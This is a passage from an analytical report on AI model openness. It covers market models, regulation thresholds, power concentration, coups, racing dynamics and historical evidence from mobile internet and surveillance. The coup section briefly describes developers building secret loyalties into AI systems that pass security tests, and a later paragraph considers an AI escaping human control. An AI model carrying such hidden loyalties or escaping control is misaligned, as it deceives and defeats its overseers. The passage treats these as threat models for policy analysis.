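| Second-period effort | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 7.0 |
| Deployer's profit | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Benefit to users | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule barely increases openness, because the incumbent was already close to the maximum, but it multiplies the fee by five, and only the entrant gains. The trap occurs only if the incumbent would have chosen Dominate without the rule and learning is strong enough for the first-period loss to outweigh the second-period gain. In this illustration, it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, which is about 4% of the range studied.

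Welfare and influence can therefore move in opposite directions. A full-openness rule cannot raise the incumbent's profit in this model, since the incumbent could have chosen full openness voluntarily. Even in the trap, the rule shifts money from the incumbent to the newcomer. A legislator might accept a 3% loss of welfare to weaken a dominant laboratory, but not if the goal is cheap applications.

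The trap shrinks or disappears under some other assumptions. Xu and colleagues find that it can disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model, because the incumbent then struggles to keep the customer anyway. In their example, it also disappears if disclosure helps the entrant much less than it helps users of the incumbent's model. If entering the market is costly, a rule can raise welfare by making entry worthwhile for a rival that would otherwise stay out.

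Subsidies can have similar side effects. If the government pays part of the deployer's bill for using a model, the deployer uses it more. This makes a high fee more attractive to the incumbent, which may switch from Dominate to Defend. In an example with a low fee of 0.8, a high fee of 2.5 and a subsidy of 0.5, the deployer's net payment rises from 0.8 to 2.0 if learning falls in a narrow range. The incumbent earns more profit and discloses less. A smaller state that subsidises the use of foreign models could therefore increase the foreign supplier's influence.

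A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee between them, and the merged firm opens its model fully because its own application can no longer switch to the entrant. The two firms' joint profit and total welfare rise if learning is strong. If learning is weak, welfare can fall because the merger reduces competition for the application, which misses out on a rival model that would be cheaper to adapt.

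### A regulator who decides what counts as open

Governments rarely require full openness. The EU's AI Act instead gives developers an incentive to meet its definition of open source by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) models such a rule as a threshold on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A developer below the threshold pays a penalty, which represents the cost of complying with those duties.

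A generalist firm owns a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm wants to adapt it to a particular field. After the regulator announces the rule, the two firms bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, after which the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes the model cheaper to improve but shifts the cost of running it to the specialist. As the generalist opens the model, it loses direct revenue and gains a smaller benefit to its reputation.

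The rule changes the generalist's behaviour only if the penalty is large enough. With t for the threshold, the penalty p must satisfy

p ≥ t[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀],

where δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε its reputational benefit, c its running costs, α₀ the model's initial performance and α₁ its performance after the specialist's work, which also equals the revenue. If the penalty is smaller, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays.

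Suppose the firms split revenue of 1 equally, the reputational benefit is 0.15, running costs are 0.01, and the specialist's improvements are small enough to ignore. The generalist then meets an openness threshold of 0.2 only if the penalty for missing it is at least 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 would require a penalty of at least 0.67, but the generalist earns only 0.49 from a closed model before any penalty. It would pay a penalty of up to 0.49 and withdraw the model if the penalty were higher, so the stricter definition of "open source" would not make the model more open.

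Qiu and colleagues assume that documenting and releasing a model safely has a cost, which rises with both the model's performance and its openness. This assumption accounts for most of the required penalty. Without the cost, a penalty of 0.07 would be enough for a threshold of 0.2. The assumption seems more plausible for training data, which a developer may have to clear of private or copyrighted material, than for finished weights, which it can simply upload.

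Who gains from regulation depends on how good the model is before the specialist improves it. If the model is weak, a moderate rule can make both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements create revenue they would otherwise miss. If it is strong, the generalist already earns well without the specialist, and regulation can at best transfer income from one firm to the other. A transfer to the specialist would weaken the generalist, but the specialist could be a start-up or one of the world's largest banks.

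Without regulation, the generalist in Qiu and colleagues' model tends to keep strong AI models closed. Habibi (2025), whose work Jamison and Yu summarise, likewise found that the incentive to release a model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier. Kimi K3 does not fit this pattern well, since Moonshot released the weights of a model close to the best American systems. Competition may explain the release. Qiu and colleagues include only one generalist, so their model leaves out the case where a firm opens a strong system to take customers from an even stronger one.

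### Control through complementary assets

Both formal models concern the price and openness of an AI model. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) argue that control depends on other factors. They build on a framework by the economist David Teece, who asked why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to others. One reason is weak appropriability, meaning inventors cannot keep the knowledge to themselves. Another is that someone else owns the complementary assets, which are the equipment and capabilities needed to turn the invention into a product.

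In AI, they expect neither patents nor secrecy to keep newcomers out for long. They nevertheless predict a highly concentrated market for general-purpose models, because incumbents control access to six complementary assets:

- computing power
- the ability to serve a model to many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- large amounts of non-public training data
- feedback from users, which improves the model and attracts more users

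Newcomers would mostly build applications on the incumbents' models, so they would depend on the incumbents much as app developers depend on smartphone platform owners. Azoulay told MIT Sloan it is a myth that open models will lead to "an entrepreneurial free-for-all".

The opposing view appeared in a Google memo that leaked in May 2023. Its author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors, because the cost of adapting open models was falling quickly. Azoulay and colleagues reply that competitors also understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop, but those companies kept their customers through better products, continuous innovation and the advantages of size.

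Downloading weights provides none of the six assets, but it can change who benefits from them. If a cloud company hosts another developer's open model, it sees how customers use the model, while the developer may learn little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives several examples, including Amazon, which built a business on open database and search software it did not own. The paper also notes that a firm needs chips, machine-learning staff, and systems for testing and monitoring to turn published weights into a working service. Few buyers of AI services have all of these.

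Anthropic's rise is evidence against the strongest form of the prediction, that newcomers will only build applications. But the company depends on computing power from older firms, including its shareholders Google and Amazon. Owning this complementary asset did not allow the older firms to keep Anthropic out, although it gave them a share of its success.

Azoulay and colleagues see two ways to avoid a market run by a few firms. Governments could break up the complementary assets or arrange for many firms to share them, but the researchers expect strong political opposition to this. Alternatively, a "rogue" technology giant might open its models to gain an advantage over the other giants. Openness could help it improve its products in neighbouring markets, attract scarce talent or influence the industry's standards. The researchers have Meta in mind, and doubt that its commitment to openness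 will last.

That doubt was reasonable. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, as Xu and colleagues note. Nvidia may be a more dependable rogue, since open models increase demand for its main product, chips. But if most open models came to run better on a competitor's chips, Nvidia would have less reason to pay for them. With either company, small firms would be relying on one incumbent's self-interest for their independence from others.

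### Whether openness makes followers dependent

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker go further and argue that openness itself can entrench large firms. Part of their critique is the complaint about open-washing, which Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, attributes to them. A company can improve its reputation by open-washing even if nobody else gains the ability to compete.

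Developers who learn a company's free tools write software that works best with its products. They also find faults, build extensions and train others, often without pay, and the company can use the results. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, describe this as selective openness, in which a dominant firm strengthens its standards and steers innovation while keeping control of the computing power that others need to build a rival. On this account, wide use of an open model may increase its owner's influence.

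Foster accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that followers gain nothing important. He treats an open model as a relationship between firms in a value chain, the series of steps from raw inputs to a finished product. In other industries, suppliers have sometimes learned from the large companies they worked for and moved on to more profitable tasks. Even a partly open model can lower costs, transfer technology and build skills in the firms that adapt it. He cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted in 2018 that the open, fast-moving culture of AI research would help Chinese companies catch up. Foster expects leading firms to keep providing these opportunities because they compete for global technological leadership and want others to adopt their systems.

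The two sides agree that companies open models in their own interest, but disagree about what users can do with them afterwards. Much depends on users' absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, organisation and infrastructure needed to use freely available technology. Nagle (2019), which Jamison and Yu cite, found that open-source software raised productivity particularly in firms that already had complementary IT capabilities. If open models work the same way, a software company in Bangalore could learn enough from one to become a competitor. A hospital that downloads the same files might only switch suppliers, though it could still benefit from lower prices.

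When a developer releases only the weights, even a capable follower learns little about how to collect the data or run the training. A developer that wants to attract customers without helping competitors therefore has a reason to release weights and keep its data methods secret. Foster's argument is strongest where developers also publish their methods.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

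Current releases fit several of these explanations. The laboratories with the best closed models also earn most of their money from models, so both the complement strategy and the model by Qiu and colleagues predict that they will stay closed. The two would make different predictions about a chip maker that had the best AI model in the world. If it released the weights, that would support the complement strategy, whereas selling access would suggest that the quality of the AI model matters more than the firm's other business.

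Cloud companies' profits after a strong open release help show who gains from it. If fees for models fall but the profit on each hour of machine time does not, the owners of complementary assets are capturing the gain, as Azoulay and colleagues would expect. If competition between hosts also drives down the price of machine time, more of the gain goes to customers. A rise in total cloud revenue could not distinguish these cases, because it could come from extra use at a lower profit margin.

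Learning that ties customers to a model could explain a large number of adapted versions, such as the more than 150,000 that Hugging Face counts for Qwen, but Xu and colleagues point out that better capabilities or marketing could too. They propose giving application teams different amounts of practice with the incumbent's model, then assigning them new tasks on that model and an unfamiliar one, with the same quality target. If practice reduces costs only on the familiar model, it creates the lock-in that their results require. If it reduces costs equally on both, a mandatory disclosure rule is much less likely to cause an openness trap.

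Researchers can test how a legal threshold for openness affects developers by comparing releases before and after the rule takes effect. Developers who respond to the rule should open their models just enough to qualify for the exemption, since further openness costs them revenue without earning another one. If they stay closed and pay for the extra paperwork, the penalty for staying closed is too small or the definition of openness is too strict.

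Settling the dispute over dependence would require following the same users through several generations of models. Foster's argument implies that some firms that start by adapting a free model will later train their own, or at least change suppliers at little cost. Widder, West and Whittaker's critique suggests that most will keep building on the large firms' tools and wait for the next release. The clearest test comes when a major developer stops releasing weights, because its users must then replace the model themselves, find another supplier or start paying.

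## Arguments about concentrated power and political stability

Economic models of openness deal with who earns money from AI, while philosophers and writers on AI safety have mainly debated whether wide access would stop a small group from seizing power and whether it would make disasters more likely. Most of their arguments concern systems far more capable than today's. Nobody can test these arguments directly yet, so assessing them depends largely on examining their premises and the kind of access each one supports.

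### Many holders who check one another

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they gave an early argument for wide access to AI. They assumed that most people mean well and that no single AI system would be vastly stronger than the rest. The well-meaning majority could then use its systems to contain the few people who misuse theirs, and nobody could dominate. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which Altman compared this to the way humanity's collective force contains its worst members.

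The founders were less consistent about what they would release. Altman said in the interview that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The laboratory's website promised to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that when Sutskever wrote in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI has since cited the exchange as evidence that Musk never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI, a claim that served its interests in a dispute with him.

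The argument supports wide use of capable AI, which a company can provide through a paid interface. It supports releasing the model's weights only if the company is one of the actors whose power needs checking, since a company that controls everyone's access can withdraw it.

Bostrom objected that many AI systems could exist without any of them acting in people's interests. If they are copies of one template, they may all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because developers can reuse each other's code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes a version of this problem in current models. When many applications use the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it, and the model's developer cannot make the applications' owners install a fix. Closed development has a similar weakness if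 one company builds most of the systems, so Bostrom considered the net effect of openness on diversity ambiguous.

Equal access to a model does not make its users equally powerful, since those with more chips can run more copies. Bostrom doubted that a balance between AI systems would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. Without one, he thought, the situation might resemble seventeenth-century Europe, with people in the position of small principalities that had to seek the protection of whichever alliance of stronger states seemed likely to win.

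### Exclusive access and coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more specific case against giving a few people exclusive access to the best AI systems. People who want to seize a state usually need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. If only a few people can use the best systems for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, they could gain power that nobody else could detect or resist.

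They also describe two dangers that can arise without exclusive access. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that later pass security tests and enter military service. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, buying from several independent suppliers, and sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders.

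None of these measures requires a developer to publish weights. A legislature's auditors could use a laboratory's strongest model under supervision without the public receiving a copy. Such access might prevent more coups than an open release would, if the laboratory publishes only last year's model and keeps a much stronger one for internal use. Open weights help outsiders look for hidden loyalties in a model, but outsiders who find none in the public version can infer little about a modified copy inside a defence ministry.

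Sharing an AI system with several official bodies protects least against a coup where the overseers depend on the people they oversee. A president who appoints the auditors may be able to dismiss them, and auditors who discover a plot still need courts or security forces that will act on it. In a country without independent institutions, one ruler may control all of these bodies and so have several ways to use the system. Publishing the model's weights avoids the need to choose overseers, but it also gives the model to generals, militias and foreign governments that might attempt a coup of their own.

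Alexander was less worried about concentrated access. He argued that a government would notice a company that was becoming a rival and would break it up or regulate it. His argument depends on AI progressing slowly enough for officials to react. Government intervention also offers no protection when the person seizing power already leads the government, which is one of the cases Davidson and colleagues consider.

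### Capability as bargaining power

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry that ordinary people could gradually lose power. They argue that states and companies invest in people partly because they depend on their work, and that this reason disappears if AI can do the work instead. They compare this to states that neglect their citizens because their income comes from natural resources rather than taxes on labour. They conclude that people will keep their bargaining power only if they can still provide something powerful institutions need.

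Their programme is to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and strengthen democratic institutions. Diffusion includes open weights, tools that assist workers instead of replacing them, easier ways to adapt a model to local knowledge, affordable hardware and control over one's own data. Open models matter partly because of price. If a system that can replace a skilled worker costs about $20,000 a year, an employer can easily afford it but many individuals cannot. Competition from open models could shorten the period in which only employers benefit.

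Owning a capable model does not by itself make a worker useful to an employer, because if the model is free, the employer can run it too. Price cuts that help a self-employed translator also make it cheaper for a publisher to stop hiring translators. Workers' bargaining power must therefore come from something the employer cannot download, such as a customer's trust, a factory's records or a legal right to a share of profits. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they emphasise local data and personal judgement.

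They also acknowledge that helping workers compete with AI is a temporary solution, and that people would later depend on owning parts of the AI economy and on democratic institutions that share its income. Their estimate of how much time remains now looks optimistic. They expected it to take almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, based on measurements by the research organisation METR that then showed task lengths doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the same progress would take a little over four years.

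### When attack is cheaper than defence

The mutual-check argument holds only if defence is affordable. Bostrom considered a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. He expected that if many independent actors could make it, somebody would eventually release it, by accident, in war, for blackmail or out of a wish to end the world. If AI makes such weapons available, each additional holder of the AI increases the risk.

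A simple calculation shows when a well-meaning majority is enough. Let h be the share of all AI capability in hostile hands. Let D be the cost of protecting everyone from an attack, divided by the cost of launching it. If everyone else devotes their capability to defence, they can afford full protection when

(1 − h)/h ≥ D.

If hostile actors hold 1% of capability, the left side is 99. Suppose they might attack any of 1,000 water companies, and protecting each company takes as much capability as attacking one. D is then 1,000, and the defenders can protect only about a tenth of the companies. But if one software patch protects them all and takes as much capability as one attack, D is 1, and the defenders have far more capability than they need. The case for wide access is therefore much stronger for software flaws that a shared patch can fix than for threats that require new equipment in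 every building.

An open release can be dangerous even if it leaves h unchanged. Suppose an attack needs 10 units of capability and a small extremist group has 6. Doubling everyone's capability leaves every share the same but gives the group 12 units, enough for the attack. If one successful attack would kill millions of people, the majority's greater capability does little to protect them unless it has already built the defence.

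Open weights also benefit defenders, who, as Tse and colleagues note, can inspect and adapt a model and run it on their own machines when they respond to an attack. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest models takes considerable computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a company that develops open models and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers can manage the risks of release.

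Even so, the framework recommends stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't monitor those users or recall the files. Drago and Laine would make defence easier by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and installing ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems. These measures could make wide access safer, but refitting a city's buildings takes years, and a dangerous model can spread in a day. Experiments are needed to measure how much current models help an attacker.

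### A race too close to pause

Openness also affects how careful developers are before release. Bostrom argued that shared algorithms bring competitors closer together, so the leader has less time to make its system safe. If safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a nine-month lead can finish it and still be first. If published research reduces that lead to three months, a less careful rival can overtake the developer. The same problem arises if a safe system works less well, and Bostrom gave the example of one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

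In Alexander's example, if a careful developer, Dr. Good, publishes her findings while she is still testing, a careless one, Dr. Amoral, can use them immediately, so the most careless person sets the pace. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* recounts that Sutskever was thinking of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise from modest to superhuman AI, when he warned against publishing everything.

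The number of competitors matters as well as the distance between them. If each independently has a 5% chance of being willing to proceed without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 14% with three competitors and 79% with thirty. Real developers' choices are not independent, because they influence each other, but adding competitors is very unlikely to reduce the chance that at least one is reckless.

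A long lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to pause. If the leader is amoral, closed development protects the lead of the most dangerous participant and prevents outsiders from examining the system. Bostrom thought outside researchers might contribute relatively more to safety than to performance, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Publishing methods may also do little to shorten the lead if it comes mostly from computing power, as the "Secret Sauce" study's comparison of private and shared techniques suggests.

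Drago and Laine add that an AI that escaped human control would face more resistance if the rest of the world also had capable systems. This argument holds only if the escaped system improves slowly enough for others to respond. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. That is reasonable for a framework about current models, but Bostrom and Alexander were writing about systems that nobody has yet built.

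### More parties to an agreement

Some dangers might require governments and developers to agree on common limits. Bostrom argued that agreement may be easier if fewer actors have advanced AI at first. If each party independently has a 95% chance of accepting a limit and one refusal prevents agreement, the chance of agreement is 86% with three parties and 21% with thirty. By increasing the number of actors, openness would therefore make a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, less likely.

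Bostrom also feared that competing owners would copy digital workers until the income from another copy barely covered the cost of its electricity and hardware. If those workers could suffer, one country's laws might not protect them, because their owners could move the software abroad within seconds. A singleton could set rules for the whole world. But this argument for a singleton depends on digital minds having experiences that matter morally, and on global rules protecting them better than local ones.

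A singleton, meaning a single authority with global control, could itself be tyrannical, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Drago and Laine quote PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international body to approve the training of powerful models, as conceding that centralisation would create "a single point of failure". They compare proposals for centralising AI to the communist promise of a dictatorship that was meant to be temporary but instead gave Stalin the means to rule by terror.

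Some agreements are also easier to reach than the number of people with copies of a model would suggest. A treaty to limit the training of new models needs the consent of only those who can train them. If a few governments control most of the necessary chips, they could still agree to such a treaty after millions of people have downloaded the weights of older models. But they could not prevent the harm people can cause with those older models just by agreeing among themselves.

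### How openness could strengthen governments

If open models spread a dangerous capability, states could eventually gain power. A closed developer can block a customer or tighten a safeguard when someone misuses its model. After an open release, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to monitor users or control the chips and materials they need. If it also required licences, that would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. A release intended to distribute power could therefore lead to closer surveillance of citizens and more obstacles for small developers.

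Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) provided the theory for this response, although it is about technology in general, not open AI specifically. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* uses nuclear weapons as an example of luck, since civilisation might not have survived if they had been easy to make.

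Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and no global authority can reliably solve the gravest problems of cooperation between states. People's motives also vary so widely that somebody is likely to use any destructive technology that becomes available. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade.

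Bostrom concluded from these premises that general protection would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He illustrated this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. Drago and Laine treat this as a proposal. A reader replied to the critical essay that Bostrom claimed only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently destructive biological technology became available to individuals. The passage reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* falls between these readings. It gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. Bostrom thought its strength was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

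The hypothesis establishes neither that probability nor that open AI brings a black ball closer. The latter depends on how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker already has. Even if both were established, a government with a panopticon might use it to end democracy and still fail to stop the attack. Narrower measures could be enough for some threats. For example, Drago and Laine support requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to identify their customers, which is a form of surveillance but does not require anyone to wear a camera.

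Governments' reactions would also depend on the kind of incident. Drago and Laine expect little change after an apparent malfunction or a small case of misuse. They expect a rival country to accelerate its own AI development after a disaster of foreign origin. They predict strong centralisation if an AI system attempts mass killing on its own, or if a person uses AI to cause a catastrophe and AI's role is clear. Open weights might make catastrophic misuse more likely but AI's role harder to prove, because the developer has no record of who used the model. Investigators could, for example, argue for years about whether AI had contributed to a pandemic.

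Closed AI can also strengthen governments, and more directly. A ministry that wants to know what citizens ask their AI systems can get records from a few companies more easily than from millions of privately owned computers. Openness therefore increases surveillance only if the powers that governments acquire in response to misuse outweigh the privacy that people gain by running models themselves. Studies of unrest and surveillance give some evidence about those powers, but they cover earlier technologies.

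### Release policies compared

The arguments support different kinds of access. Under full release, a developer publishes the weights as soon as the model is ready. Under staged release, the developer first gives access to testers and to people who defend likely targets, widens access as they fix weaknesses, and may eventually publish the weights. Under selected access, only approved overseers, such as legislators' auditors, courts and safety institutes, can examine and use the unreleased system.

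The table compares the likely effects on three aims, assuming that the model is near the frontier and could help with attacks.

| Aim | Full release | Staged release | Selected access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing governments and firms influential | Favours owners of hardware; hurts sellers of closed models | Gives established institutions time to adapt, and an advantage to those chosen first | Favours the governments that appoint overseers and protects the developer's sales |
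| Prevent concentrated power | Ends exclusive access to this model, but not to hardware or unreleased models | Leaves a temporary advantage, which may be long enough to exploit | Works if overseers are independent and can stop the developer |
| Preserve political stability | Exposes the public to misuse before defences are ready | Allows some repairs first, if testers find the danger | Spreads dangerous capability least, but does not stop a coup that overseers support |

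If a model is exceptionally good at finding software faults, a government concerned mainly with stability would want banks, hospitals and power companies to use it for several months before anyone else. This would also help those incumbents, since their smaller competitors would have to wait. A government concerned about the developer's power would want independent overseers to have access to the model from the first day, including the version the developer uses internally. Publishing the weights immediately would weaken the developer's hold on the market, but it would also give criminals a chance to find faults before hospitals had repaired them.

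Preventing concentrated power and keeping a country stable conflict more in a dictatorship. If the ruler chose the overseers, giving only selected people access to a model would keep the ruler in power and might keep the country peaceful. Someone trying to prevent concentrated power might prefer to publish the weights so that journalists and opposition groups could use them, even if that made the country somewhat less stable. But publishing them would not reduce the ruler's power much if the police had most of the country's chips.

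Staged release has an advantage whichever aim a government prefers: it keeps more choices available, because nobody can recall published weights. But it also leaves those choices with the developer, who could describe a permanent monopoly as an early stage of release. A fixed date for widening access, or an independent body that can order it, would limit that discretion.

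## What earlier technologies did to those in power

Nobody has yet been able to study how freely available AI affects a political order over a decade. But researchers have studied the spread of mobile internet, police surveillance software and new kinds of warship, and free operating systems have existed long enough to show which companies they hurt. All of these differ from a downloadable AI model, and some of their lessons apply to AI much better than others.

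### Mobile internet and approval of governments

3G, the third generation of mobile networks, was the first to let people browse the web freely and share videos from a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied how it affected people's views of their governments. They used Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, which asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread. They used coverage maps to measure what share of each region's population 3G reached each year.

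Networks reached different regions at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in opinion where coverage grew quickly and where it grew slowly, after adjusting for income, unemployment and other differences. They estimated that going from no coverage to full coverage lowers confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 points over the decade, so the typical loss was about 2.5 points. They separately studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, where average coverage rose by 53 points.

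| Outcome | Average level | Effect of a decade's growth in 3G |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government, worldwide | 51% | −2.5 points |
| The same, rural residents only | 54% | −3.5 points |
| Belief that the government is corrupt, worldwide | 77% | +1.4 points |
| Vote for the governing party, Europe | 30% | −4.7 points |
| Vote for right-wing populists, Europe | 13.6% | +4.6 points |
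| Vote for left-wing populists, Europe | 6.5% | +3.6 points |

To check whether phone companies happened to build networks where people were already turning against the government, Guriev and colleagues looked at 452 regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in one year. Approval fell just after the jump and had not been declining before it. They also compared regions with more and less lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction, especially in poorer countries. This gave an effect in the same direction but more than twice as large in the poorer half of countries, so the direction is better established than the size. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, did not lower approval, and 3G did not change people's confidence in the local police, whom they can judge without the internet.

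Much of the effect seems to come from news about corruption. When analysts reported more corruption in a country, belief that the government was clean fell clearly in regions with full 3G coverage but hardly at all in regions without it. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government.

Censorship made the largest difference. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on approval of the government. Approval fell by more than average where governments controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. This pattern remained when the researchers allowed the effect of 3G to vary with a country's continent, income and level of democracy. Some people in censored countries may hide their opinions from interviewers, which could mask a real effect, but this doesn't as easily explain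 the strong effect in countries that censor only newspapers and television.

The evidence for the election results is weaker, because lightning does not predict the spread of 3G in Europe and the results therefore depend entirely on the timing of coverage. They are also odd if voters were simply learning about bad government, because non-populist opposition parties gained nothing and populists in office lost votes too. Turnout fell by about 2 points.

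The main lesson for open AI is that it could help people find information a government wants to suppress, but would not by itself spread that information widely. A model running on a laptop does not show the same video to a million people in one evening. It could help a journalist search a leak like the Panama Papers, which contained 11.5 million documents on offshore companies, but readers would still need an uncensored channel to see the result. But a government that can block a website cannot easily remove a downloaded model from people's computers. To suppress the model's answers, it would have to rely on the developer to train the model not to give them, and on nobody reversing that training.

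The study also uses "incumbent" in a narrow sense. A governing party that loses 5 points may lose office, but its successor inherits the same army, tax office and police. Effects on protest can also differ from effects on opinion. As Guriev and colleagues recount, Manacorda and Tesei found that 2G helped Africans organise protests during economic downturns but did not make the average person think worse of the government. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the social network VK increased both protests and support for the regime in Russia. AI that helps a motivated minority to organise might similarly produce more unrest without the government losing its majority.

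### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government can also use new technology against the people who threaten it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happened with facial recognition in China. It matches 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats from 2014–2020 news reports with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Of those contracts, 28,023 were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies.

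After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings, local security agencies bought more facial recognition software in the next quarter. One standard deviation more unrest, about 18 events, increased purchases by 0.2 standard deviations. Most prefectures never see 18 extra events in a quarter, so the estimate mainly reflects places with serious trouble. To rule out that growing cities simply had more unrest and more purchases, the researchers also looked at unrest brought on by the weather, since thunder and rain affect whether people gather, and the estimate almost doubled. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and police forces that had acquired the software later hired fewer officers, with a larger share hired for desk work.

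It is harder to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that expect unrest buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it. In prefectures whose security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather led to about a quarter less unrest. Where the agencies had more of both software and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

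Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so something else about heavily equipped prefectures might explain part of the result. The researchers checked past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none of them accounted for it. The estimate for software alone is not very precise, and in some versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

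Repression benefited a group of newer companies as well as the political incumbent. Within two years of its first contract with a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half, and many of these were for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting, although the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

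None of this depended on open models. Chinese police could afford to buy the software, and making it free would have saved them some money. Protesters could then have used it too, but they would still have lacked the street cameras and identity records. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Similarly, a language model that reads intercepted messages would be useful for surveillance mainly to whoever can intercept them. Openness might matter more to a poorer government that already has cameras or phone records but cannot pay a specialist company to analyse them.

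### Armed forces that could not absorb an innovation

Between states, a technology's effect depends on which of them can use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread widely and others do not. He argues that an adopter needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. If an innovation requires a lot of money and organisational change, only a few states adopt it, and the gap between them and other states grows.

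Michael Horowitz's clearest example is the aircraft carrier. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his book, recounts how carriers became well known after the Second World War while the practice of fighting with them spread much less. Knowing how the Americans used carriers was not enough to match them, because a navy also needed a very expensive ship and had to learn to run an airfield at sea as part of a fleet. Most countries dropped out, relied on the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead.

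An innovation can also hurt whoever has the most to replace. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started behind but had fewer old ships to replace, so it was able to narrow the gap, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. Britain still had the wealth and shipyards to build new ships, and it had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914.

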